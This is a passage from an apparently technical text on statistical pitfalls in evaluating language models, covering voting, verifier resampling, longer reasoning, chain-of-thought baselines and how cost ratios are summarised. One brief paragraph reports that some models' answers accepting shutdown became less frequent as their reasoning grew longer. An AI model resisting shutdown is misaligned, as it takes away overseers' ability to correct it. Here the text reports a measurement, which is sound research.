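| 101 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

Average accuracy peaks at 17 votes and then declines. Votes settle sooner on the easier questions because 0.7 is further from one half than 0.4 is, so most of the gains arrive before most of the losses. With unlimited votes, accuracy rises by 30 points on 60% of the questions and falls by 40 points on the rest, which the system now always gets wrong. The aggregate gain is two points.

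In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of this effect. They ran GPT-3.5 on four multiple-choice benchmarks and found that accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. Average accuracy can also fall before it recovers, for example when the easier questions have $p=0.65$ and the harder ones $p=0.1$, because the harder ones settle first.

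They also derive the best number of votes for a mixture of two difficulties. If a share $\alpha$ of questions has success probability $p_1$ above one half and the rest have $p_2$ below it, and the average rises before it falls, the peak is near

$$K^*=2\,\frac{\log\!\left[\dfrac{\alpha\,(2p_1-1)}{(1-\alpha)(1-2p_2)}\right]}{\log\!\left[\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right]} .$$

For the mixture in the table this gives 16.5, which agrees with the peak at 17. (The conditions printed in their theorem on the shape of the curve wrongly imply that this mixture improves steadily. The recurrence in the proof, which is the one derived above, gives the peak.)

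When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer. On one claim from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so voting made it nearly certain to be right. On another claim, a single call gave the right verdict 34% of the time, but a large vote would almost never have been right because one particular wrong verdict came up 56% of the time.

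Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to results from up to 100 calls and used it to predict accuracy at other numbers of calls, with good agreement on AVeriTeC. This helps a developer choose one number of votes for a whole test set. It doesn't help on questions where the most common answer is wrong, since any number of votes above one lowers accuracy on those questions in the two-answer case. The argument depends only on how often each answer appears, so it also applies to models newer than GPT-3.5, which will still give a wrong answer most often on some questions.

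Voting can also limit the damage from revision. *Refining Over Resampling* tested a system that draws eight solutions to a maths problem, puts each through four rounds of self-critique and revision, and then takes the most common answer. Individual revisions were noisy, but the vote suppressed isolated harmful ones and kept improvements that several solutions shared. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.6%, against 79.0% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 29.4% to 58.0%, a gain so large that repaired formatting may account for some of it. Both votes used eight solutions, but the revised ones took more computation, at 13 model calls each (one to write the solution and three in each round). A vote among many more unrevised solutions would have been a fairer comparison.

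According to the voting formula, this protection works on questions that the model usually gets right, but voting magnifies the harm from revision on questions that the model gets right about half the time. Suppose revision lowers the chance that each solution is right from 0.8 to 0.7. The accuracy of an eleven-way vote then falls from 0.99 to 0.92, a smaller loss than the ten points on a single solution. If revision instead lowers the chance from 0.55 to 0.45, the vote's accuracy falls from 0.63 to 0.37.

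### Resampling until a verifier accepts

A system with a verifier can keep trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Let $t$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a right answer and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. On a problem with success probability $p$, one attempt yields a right, accepted answer with probability $pt$ and a wrong, accepted answer with probability $(1-p)f$. Rejected attempts lead only to a fresh attempt with the same odds, so the answer that the system finally returns is right with probability

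$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f} .$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but don't make the accepted answer more reliable. The table assumes a fairly good verifier, with $t=1$ and $f=0.05$.

| Success probability $p$ | Average attempts until acceptance | Accuracy of the accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 0.51 |
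| 0.005 | 18.3 | 0.09 |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$, which is 20 here. At $p=0.005$ the odds start at 1 to 199, so they rise only to about 1 to 10. For 90% of accepted answers on such problems to be right, $f$ would have to be below about 0.06%. A proof checker meets that standard because it accepts no wrong proofs, but unit tests and language models acting as judges often don't.

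As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, an accepted answer is more likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt. Extra attempts do harm by replacing reports of failure with wrong answers. On a problem with $p=0.005$, a system that stops after one attempt returns a wrong answer about 5% of the time and otherwise reports failure. If it may try 100 times, it returns a wrong answer, approved by the verifier, about 90% of the time.

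Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured such false acceptances on programming tasks. They had models write programs for HumanEval until one passed the benchmark's original unit tests, then ran that program on HumanEval+, which has many more tests. One program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

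The more attempts it took to get a program that passed the tests, the more likely that program was to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the mix of tasks because, as with pass@k, the tasks that remain after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where false acceptances are more common. The formula predicts this even if the tests are equally strict on every task, because $p$ is lower on the remaining tasks.

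They also assigned a penalty to each false acceptance. If the penalty for accepting a wrong program is $C$ times the value of accepting a right one, and computation is not penalized, another attempt at a problem is worthwhile only when an accepted answer would be right with probability above $C/(1+C)$. With $C=4$ and the verifier in the table, that requires $p$ to be above one sixth. $p$ is unknown, but every rejection makes a low value more likely, so at some point the system should stop. In the experiment with $C=4$, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

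The size of these effects depends heavily on the tests. Stroebl and colleagues say that tasks with poor unit tests largely account for the difference between weak and strong models. They count a task as having poor tests if fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct, as happened on 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks. But a task can also fall below 90% because it is hard, so the result doesn't separate poor tests from difficulty.

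Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, come closer to measuring $t$ and $f$ themselves. They used 15 language models both to write and to judge answers to more than 4,000 problems in maths, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. They divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, defined by how often the 15 models solved each problem. Verifiers accepted right answers less often on harder problems, but how often they accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend. If this pattern holds, accepted answers are less reliable on hard problems mainly because right answers are rarer there, and somewhat because verifiers reject more of the right answers.

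The verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. When they wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39.1% of the time.

The rate $f$ depended on which model wrote the answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer was right by about 3 for the weaker model and only 1.2 for the stronger one. On a problem with even odds, 76% of accepted answers would be right for the weaker model and 55% for the stronger one.

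This seems to conflict with the programming result, in which weaker models' accepted answers were more often wrong, because the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends on $p$ as well as on $f$, and a weaker model usually has a lower $p$. A stronger model produces more right answers, but a verifier catches fewer of its errors. With GPT-4o as the verifier and a set of moderately easy maths problems, the second effect was large enough to shrink Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

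Verifiers show some promise on hard problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended maths problems, step by step. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would only have matched the share written correctly, so the models detected some of their own errors. But the accuracy of accepted answers depends on how often a verifier approves wrong solutions, which the overall share of correct judgements doesn't show.

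### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens in total, before they answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In their controlled design, they asked for more or less reasoning, using phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget, or the effort setting on OpenAI's models. In their natural design, they let the model decide how long to reason. They drew five answers to each question, ranked them by reasoning length and compared accuracy across the ranks.

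In one task, the model answers a trivial counting question surrounded by distractions. It reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads irrelevant probabilities or a piece of Python code, and has to say how many fruits it has. There were 2,500 questions with each kind of distraction. Another task consists of 200 logic-grid puzzles, in which the model uses a list of clues to work out who has which property.

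| Task and model | Controlled: more reasoning requested | Natural: longer answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with probabilities, Claude Opus 4 | Falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Counting with five probability statements, DeepSeek R1 | No such fall | Falls from 70% to 30% |
| Counting with Python code, Claude Opus 4 | Falls from nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
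| Logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | Rises, falls, then recovers | Falls |
| Logic puzzles, OpenAI o3 | Mostly within noise, rises on the largest grids | Falls |
| Logic puzzles, DeepSeek R1 | Falls | Falls most steeply |

In the counting tasks, the models' written reasoning often reached the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. A third task was to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model a few examples of students with known grades largely corrected this.

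Longer reasoning can change stated attitudes as well as accuracy. On questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning grew longer, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy.

Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find inverse scaling, so the results don't show how common it is. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K, they found that accuracy stayed high with extended reasoning. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports negative scaling on questions that depend on factual knowledge, so the effect isn't confined to artificial tests.

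### Does length cause the errors?

Confusion may make a model both write more and answer wrongly. Long answers would then be less accurate even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

The simplest version of this problem comes from differences between questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model's accuracy is 90% on the easy ones and 30% on the hard ones, regardless of answer length. The model writes a long answer to 20% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. Its short answers will be right 78% of the time and its long ones 42% of the time, although length doesn't affect accuracy on any question.

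Models tend to write more on harder questions. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 models for a final answer without any working and recorded how often the models wrote a long reply anyway. They measured each question's difficulty as the percentage of other models' short answers to it that were wrong. For every ten-point increase in difficulty, the odds of a long reply rose by 11% on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

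Problem difficulty can also distort predictions of whether a run will succeed. Earlier studies had reported that a model's internal activations can be used to make such predictions early in a run, sometimes within the first four tokens. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found that these early signals mostly identified hard problems rather than runs that were going wrong. The usual score for such predictions is the probability that a successful run ranks above a failed one, with 0.5 for chance. In Bulut's reconstruction of one of the studies, predictions from the first four tokens scored 0.849 across all problems but 0.496 among runs on the same problem. On a separate collection of 192,000 answers from DeepSeek R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that used no information from the run itself scored 0.873.

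Gema and colleagues' natural design avoids this error because it ranks five answers to the same question by length, so every question contributes equally to every rank. It can't rule out that confusion causes both the length and the error within a question. One of the five runs may misread a clue, struggle with the contradictions that follow and end up both longest and wrong. Stopping that run early might not have helped.

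The controlled design is better evidence about cause, since the researchers chose how much reasoning to request. It shows no fall like DeepSeek R1's from 70% to 30%, and its results on logic puzzles are much more mixed, so confusion probably explains a good part of the natural pattern. Confusion can't easily explain Claude Opus 4's losses on the counting tasks, which appear in both designs. But asking a model to think harder changes the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning, and may itself suggest that a trivial question contains a trick.

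Bulut's experiments instead gave two small models hard limits of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The models made four fresh attempts at each of several dozen MATH problems of intermediate difficulty, none of which they had solved almost immediately. A problem counted as solved if at least three attempts succeeded. As the limit grew, the share that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10–12%, so an average over the two models would not describe either one.

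For Gemma-4, the success rate fell at least once on 18 of 40 problems as the limit was raised, and on five of them it fell by at least 50 percentage points in one step. Bulut reads these drops as overthinking, but four attempts per limit are too few to establish that. If a problem has even odds of success at every limit, a drop that large occurs by chance in 14% of comparisons between one limit and the next, and each problem has three such comparisons.

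### Right answers that turn wrong

The average for each length can't show whether a particular run reached the right answer and then moved away from it. To find out, researchers pause a run at several checkpoints and make the model answer from the reasoning it has written so far. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses checkpoints to track the distribution of possible answers, and sorts both successful and failed runs by how dominant the right answer was at each one.

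Dominance matters because a single right answer at a checkpoint may be a guess. Suppose a model guesses independently among four options at nine checkpoints and again at the end. It will be right at some checkpoint and wrong at the end 69% of the time. Real checkpoint answers are less independent because they share most of their reasoning, but on hard questions guessing could still produce many apparent losses. Rerunning the question doesn't rule out guessing, since a question on which the model tends to guess will produce the same pattern again.

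A better test compares stopping at the checkpoint with continuing from the same partial reasoning. Let $a$ be the chance of a right answer if the model stops, and $v$ the chance if it continues. Continuing is harmful at that point if $a > v$. The evaluator can estimate both by sampling many immediate answers and many continuations. If 80% of the immediate answers are right but only 60% of the continuations end up right, further reasoning lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. If both figures are 50%, half the continuations will still end wrong, including some that began from a right answer, but stopping would be no better on average.

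Bulut's measurements suggest that undecided states of this kind are common. He cut runs off at various points and sampled continuations of up to 1,024 further reasoning tokens. For 148 partial runs whose first four continuations had mixed results, he drew four more. Of the 148 partial runs, 55 had three to five successes out of eight, which is too many to explain if every partial run was bound to succeed or fail. A switch from right to wrong after an undecided state may therefore be due to chance.

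He also compared continuing a run with starting again under the same total token budget. Continuing did better in all nine cases where he could match the budgets exactly, by a median of 31 points. This is evidence that reasoning already written is usually useful, but he had selected these runs because their late continuations mostly succeeded, which biases the comparison towards continuing. Fresh attempts usually caught up when given a larger budget, so in most of these cases the earlier reasoning saved computation rather than making an otherwise impossible problem solvable.

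### Baselines that already reason

The measured gain from reasoning also depends on whether the model reasons in the baseline condition. Many evaluations compare chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, with direct answering. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the direct-answer condition too.

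In the requested-answer baseline, the model was asked for the final answer alone. In the forced-answer baseline, the opening of the answer was written into the model's reply, which was cut off after at most 16 more tokens. On MATH-500, 43% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of these long replies contained real reasoning. The long replies were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for chain-of-thought.

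The most accurate model in the study, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode switched off, gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. Its requested answers were long for 79% of the questions. If long replies are about as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, the gain over requested answers should come only from the other 21% of questions. The expected gain is then $0.21\times16.0\approx3.4$ points, close to the 2.7 observed.

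The choice of baseline also changed which of two models gained more in about one in five pairs on each of the three main benchmarks. On GSM8K, it reversed the sign of a different intervention's average effect. Showing the models five solved examples, with answers but no working, lowered accuracy by 5.7 points relative to requested answers but raised it by 2.9 points relative to forced answers. The examples nearly eliminated unprompted reasoning, an advantage that only the requested baseline had.

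The distortion varies across instances. Where the baseline model reasoned anyway, the evaluator is comparing two reasoned answers and will find little difference. Since models reason anyway more often on harder questions, a breakdown by difficulty can make reasoning look least useful on the questions where it helps most.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A developer whose product will ask for a short answer should measure the gain over that request, including any reasoning the model adds by itself. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of written reasoning needs something closer to the forced answer, although interrupting a model can change its answers in other ways. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models. When the team chose models by their gains over forced answers but deployed them with requested ones, it lost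 an extra 13 points of gain per chosen model on MATH-500. Flagship models from three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off, so evaluators have to construct the direct answer, and the measured gain depends on how they construct it.

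## Per-instance ratios and ratios of totals

The effects so far have been differences in success probability. For costs, running times and error counts, evaluators more often report a ratio, as in "40% fewer tokens". Unlike differences, per-instance ratios don't generally average to the ratio of the totals, so evaluators can get several different percentages from the same results.

Let $b_i$ be the baseline cost of instance $i$ and $t_i$ its cost with the intervention, so that $t_i/b_i$ is below 1 when the intervention saves something. The three common summaries are the ratio of totals, the mean of the per-instance ratios and their geometric mean:

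$$R_{\text{total}}=\frac{\sum_i t_i}{\sum_i b_i},\qquad R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{t_i}{b_i},\qquad R_{\text{geo}}=\Big(\prod_i\frac{t_i}{b_i}\Big)^{1/n} .$$

The geometric mean of the ratios is the exponential of their average logarithm. Suppose a test set has one long task and one short one, and we measure how many tokens each uses.

| | Before | After | After ÷ before | Before ÷ after |
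|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Short task | 100 | 200 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean of ratios | – | – | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Totals and their ratio | 1,100 | 700 | 0.64 | 1.57 |

The mean ratio shows a 25% increase in cost when the intervention is switched on, and also when it is switched off. The geometric mean shows no change, but the developer's total bill falls by 36% when the intervention is switched on.

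### Weighting by baseline

Each cost $t_i$ equals $b_i$ times the ratio $t_i/b_i$, so

$$\frac{\sum_i t_i}{\sum_i b_i}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{t_i}{b_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j} .$$

The ratio of totals is therefore the mean of the per-instance ratios weighted by baseline cost. In the example, the long task has a weight of 10/11 and the short one 1/11, so the ratio of totals is 0.64.

Write $r_i$ for $t_i/b_i$ and $\bar b$ for the average baseline cost. The average of $b_i r_i$ is the product of the two averages plus their covariance, so dividing by $\bar b$ gives

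$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{mean}}+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(b,r)}{\bar b} .$$

The two summaries are equal if and only if baseline resource use and ratio are uncorrelated across instances. This includes cases where every instance has the same baseline or changes by the same proportion. If the intervention saves proportionally more on instances with higher baselines, as in the example, the ratio of totals is lower than the mean ratio.

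The weights also explain why the mean ratio can be 1.25 in both directions, since each direction describes a different workload. The mean ratio of tokens with the intervention to tokens without it gives the change in total tokens for a workload that uses equal numbers of tokens on each task at baseline. Ten runs of the short task and one of the long task make up such a workload, which uses 2,000 tokens without the intervention and 2,500 with it. The reverse ratio applies to a workload that uses equal numbers of tokens on each task with the intervention. Five runs of the short task and two of the long task then use 2,000 tokens with the intervention and 2,500 without it.

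A developer who wants to know how the total bill will change should use the ratio of totals, provided the test set resembles the real workload. The geometric mean is suited to measuring the typical proportional change, because it treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite. The mean ratio gives every task equal weight whatever its size, but counts increases more heavily than decreases. A tenfold increase on one task raises the sum of the ratios by 9, while a tenfold decrease lowers it by only 0.9.

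None of the three shows whether any instance got worse. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, had AI agents speed up scientific programs and examined how to summarise the results. A speedup is baseline time divided by new time, so the ratio of totals is the harmonic mean of the speedups, weighted by baseline time. In their example, two cases have speedups of 0.75 and 1,000. The equally weighted harmonic mean is 1.5, the geometric mean is 27 and the arithmetic mean is 500, although the first case got slower. In their data, 342 submitted programs were faster than the original in total, but 102 of these were slower on at least one case, 28 of them by more than 5%. All 107 programs that were at least twice as fast in total were faster on every case.

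### The dispute over the geometric mean

Computer scientists have argued about these summaries since the 1980s, because they rate machines by running times on a set of programs. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued for the geometric mean when each time is divided by that of a reference machine. With the arithmetic mean of such ratios, the choice of reference machine can change which machine comes out ahead. With the geometric mean (GM) it can't, because the reference times $z_i$ cancel:

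$$\frac{\operatorname{GM}(x_i/z_i)}{\operatorname{GM}(y_i/z_i)}=\operatorname{GM}(x_i/y_i) .$$

In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it doesn't track the time a machine needs to finish the work.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
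| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Geometric mean | 31.6 | 31.6 | 20 |

Computers 1 and 2 have the same geometric mean, but Computer 2 finishes the work nine times faster. Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace in which two programs make up 60% and 40% of the workload. One of the three processors was the fastest by the geometric mean and the slowest by weighted average time. Smith recommends adding up the times, then dividing by the reference machine's total. As with the geometric mean, the choice of reference then can't affect the ranking.

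Smith's argument assumes that running times in the benchmark reflect the work users will do. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, defends the geometric mean for benchmarks whose running times don't reflect that work. In the SPEC suite, a standard set of processor tests, one program takes 503 seconds and another takes 113 on the same machine, but that doesn't make the slower program 4.5 times as important. The geometric mean is the right score if a given percentage improvement should count equally on every program. Nematallah argues that "R.I.P. Geomean Speedup" (2024), which recommends the harmonic mean, implicitly assumes that the programs run one after another.

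This is a good reason to distrust a benchmark's total, but it doesn't make the geometric mean an estimate of anyone's total cost. A developer who knows how often each kind of task comes up can multiply the per-instance costs by those frequencies and add the results, provided the per-instance costs are published. This gives the total Smith wanted, for the developer's own workload.

### Reasoning efficiency and serving engines

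To combine accuracy and token use in one measure of reasoning efficiency, *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) divides total correct answers by total generated tokens. The paper rejects averaging each answer's own ratio because this "can overweight short lucky successes". For example, a lucky guess after 10 tokens scores 100 correct answers per 1,000 tokens, while a hard problem solved in 10,000 tokens scores 0.1. The average of the two ratios is about 50, but the ratio of totals is two correct answers in 10,010 tokens, or about 0.2 per 1,000.

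A single efficiency figure still mixes several causes, so Kaiser and colleagues split it into parts:

$$\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{tokens}}=\frac{\text{share finished}\times\text{accuracy among finished}}{\text{average tokens per problem}} .$$

On one reasoning benchmark, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, had nearly equal accuracy (0.76 and 0.75), but o4-mini used 6,232 tokens per problem and Gemini used 14,416. Nearly all of the 2.3-fold gap in efficiency therefore came from the difference in token use.

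*ExpThink* (2026) computes accuracy per 1,000 tokens from each dataset's averages, then averages the results across datasets. The final figure is therefore a mean of ratios of totals, and datasets with short answers have the most influence on it. Suppose a model scores 95% on an easy dataset with 1,000 tokens per problem and 50% on a hard one with 10,000. The two ratios are 95 and 5, and their average is 50. Halving the tokens on the easy dataset raises the average to 97.5. Halving them on the hard dataset raises it only to 52.5, although that saves ten times as many tokens per problem.

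*Not Worth Another Token* (2026) describes a method for pruning unpromising work by research agents and gives two measures of the tokens saved. The first is the average percentage saved per report, relative to an estimate of what the same run would have used without pruning. The second compares average total tokens with those of the unpruned system, which is the figure a user who pays for the tokens needs.

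Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, used the geometric mean to compare vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models. They sent both programs identical requests, repeated each test three times and took the ratio of their delays in each repetition. Like Fleming and Wallace, they object that the arithmetic mean of ratios depends on which system is in the numerator, and they add that it is biased upwards. Smith's objection matters little here, because the three ratios are repeated measurements of one condition and no user has to wait for the sum of the delays.

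Anwar and Keshvadi's results also show that the size of a reduction depends on the scale used to measure it. Near full load with default settings, vLLM's median delay before the first token was 36.4 times SGLang's. Giving both programs the same setting for splitting up long prompts lowered the ratio to 12.3. They report that this removed 30% of the gap, measured in logarithms. On the plain scale, the excess over equal delays fell by 68%, from 35.4 to 11.3. Throughput differed by less than 5% at the remaining 12-fold ratio. vLLM was slightly too slow to keep up, so its queue grew throughout the test, and a longer test would have produced a larger ratio.

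In *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the computing resources used by software fixes from AI models and human developers. They note that related benchmarks often use the harmonic mean because they measure speedups against a fixed expert solution. Neither side is a natural reference in their comparison, so they used the geometric mean, which favours the same side whichever is the denominator. Claude Opus 5's fixes needed more processor instructions than the developers' on 86 problems and fewer on 84, but the geometric mean was 0.6% in Claude's favour because its gains were larger than its losses.

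The choice of summary can also change which system ranks first. In the main results of Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved an average of 67.4% of running time per task and Claude Opus 5.5 saved 59.4%, but Opus had the higher geometric mean speedup, at 3.94 against 3.83. The saving on a task can't exceed 100%, so going from a twofold to a fourfold speedup adds 25 percentage points to the saving, while going from fourfold to eightfold adds only 12.5. The geometric mean counts both doublings equally, which favours an agent with a few very large speedups.

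### Small and noisy denominators

A ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero, and when the baseline is near zero, small errors in it change the ratio greatly. Liu and colleagues tried dividing each agent's saving by the best saving that any agent achieved on the same task. On a program called ICON, the best saving was about 2.1%, so a saving of 1% counted as nearly half of the achievable progress. Their timings of unchanged programs varied by up to 2%, so noise alone could produce such a score.

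Interpretability research has a similar measure, the share of a performance gap that a method closes. If the floor is 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.71, a method that scores 0.74 has closed 400% of the gap. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found such values noisy and heavy-tailed, so it averages the scores before calculating the ratio.

Averaging many noisy ratios may not give a more precise estimate. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no mean or variance, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. The ratio of two independent normal variables centred on zero follows the Cauchy distribution, and the average of a thousand such ratios is no more precise than one of them.

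For a ratio of two averages, Franz describes Fieller's method, which gets a confidence interval without dividing. If the true ratio is $\rho$, then $\bar t-\rho\,\bar b$ has an expected value of zero. The 95% interval therefore contains every $\rho$ for which

$$\frac{|\bar t-\rho\,\bar b|}{\operatorname{SE}(\bar t-\rho\,\bar b)}\le 1.96 .$$

If $\bar b$ is not significantly different from zero, the resulting set of values is unbounded. This is correct, because the data are then compatible with arbitrarily large ratios. Methods that always give finite limits, including the standard bootstrap, can be badly wrong here.

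Safety evaluations often have this problem because baseline failures are rare. A fall from two failures to one in 500 runs is a 50% reduction but very weak evidence of any effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a ratio only if the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero, and gives the denominator with it. This rule is sensible, but Franz warns that reporting only the bounded intervals can make the true confidence level much lower than the stated one. A denominator whose true value is near zero passes the test mainly when noise has inflated it. Evaluators should therefore report the difference whether or not the ratio passes.

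Noise biases the mean ratio even when the baseline is far from zero. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) repeated runs of unchanged coding agents and found that the logarithm of token use had a standard deviation of 0.52 between runs on the same task. If the logarithms are normally distributed, the ratio of two independent runs has an expected value of $e^{0.52^2}\approx1.31$. The mean ratio would therefore show, on average, a 31% increase in token use when nothing had changed, while the geometric mean would be close to 1. Noise also makes small changes hard to detect. With one run per condition on each of 40 tasks, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in token use only if it is about 1.4-fold or larger.

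The ratio of totals is much less sensitive to small denominators, but a single very large denominator can dominate it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares token use with and without reasoning. In one pair, a Grok model generated 870,000 tokens without reasoning, probably because of a malfunction such as endless repetition, and 48,000 with reasoning. The paper's averages exclude this pair. Suppose nine other pairs each used 5,000 tokens without reasoning and 50,000 with it. Including the Grok pair would lower the mean ratio from 10 to 9 but the ratio of totals from 10 to 0.54, so reasoning would seem to save tokens. Summary statistics designed for extreme values can limit such effects.

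### Logarithms, differences and modelled rates

Taking the logarithm of a ratio removes the asymmetry between increases and decreases, but the result is undefined when a count is zero. Adding a small constant to every count fixes this but makes the result depend on the constant. If errors go from 0 to 1, the ratio is 3 after adding 0.5 to both counts and 101 after adding 0.01. Logarithms can also increase the influence of very large gains. In an earlier set of results from Liu and colleagues, two of the 32 tasks contributed 22% of the total score when the score was the saving in running time, and 38% when it was the logarithm of the speedup.

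Differences are defined when the baseline is zero and stay stable when it is near zero. They suit questions about total spending, although expensive instances dominate their average. Dividing one difference by another can again give an undefined or unstable result. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) measures the gain in classification score per extra token. This ratio has the same positive value for a reasoning method that loses two points and saves 100 tokens as for one that gains two points and uses 100 more, so the paper reports both differences beside the ratio.

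When failures are rare, an evaluator can model the underlying failure rates. Suppose the evaluator runs three prompts 100 times each without the intervention and 100 times each with it, and failures go from 0 to 1, from 1 to 0 and from 8 to 4. The per-prompt ratios are undefined, 0 and 0.5. Assume that the intervention multiplies every prompt's failure rate by the same factor and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. The maximum likelihood estimate of the factor is then total failures with the intervention divided by total failures without it, or 5/9. The ratio of totals is therefore a reasonable estimate of a shared proportional effect, as well as a measure of the change in the total number of failures. If the factor may differ between prompts, a hierarchical model can estimate each one while pulling the poorly measured ones towards the average.

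### Failure rates on three scales

Failure rates can be compared by difference, ratio or odds ratio. For a failure rate $p$, the odds of failure are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio is the odds with the intervention divided by the odds without it.

| Failure rate | Difference (points) | Ratio of failure rates | Ratio of success rates | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | −1 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.495 |
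| 50% to 49% | −1 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 50% to 25% | −25 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| 98% to 97% | −1 | 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.66 |

A developer could describe the change in the first row as halving failures or as raising the success rate by 1%. The odds ratio avoids this ambiguity because counting successes instead of failures simply gives its reciprocal. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is also close to the ratio of failure rates. When they are common, it is easy to misread the odds ratio of 0.33 in the third row as meaning that two-thirds of the failures have gone, when only half have. Publishing both failure rates lets readers calculate whichever comparison they need.

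The scale also affects whether an intervention seems to work differently on different instances. If the intervention halves the failure rate on every instance, the ratio is constant, but the per-instance effect $d_i$ is 1 percentage point where the baseline failure rate is 2% and 25 percentage points where it is 50%. A wide spread of $d_i$ may therefore reflect only differences in baseline difficulty.

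A further drawback of odds ratios is that the odds ratio for a whole test set may not be an average of the per-instance odds ratios. Suppose half the instances have a baseline failure rate of 90% and half have one of 10%, and the intervention has an odds ratio of 1/3 on every instance. The failure rates fall to 75% and 3.6%, so the overall rate falls from 50% to 39.3%. The overall odds ratio is therefore 0.65, which is much closer to no effect than 1/3 and cannot be a weighted average of values that all equal 1/3. The overall difference in failure rates is the average of the per-instance differences, and the overall ratio of failure rates is the average of the per-instance ratios, weighted by baseline failure rate.

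## Heavy-tailed errors and how to summarise them

A right-or-wrong score is 0 or 1 for every instance, so it can't be extreme. Token use, running time, financial losses and numerical errors have no such limit, so a handful of instances can account for much of the total. The average then depends heavily on whether the test set includes such instances and on how the intervention affects them.

### Heavy tails, skewness and mistakes

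Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a large value $x$ falls as a power of $x$:

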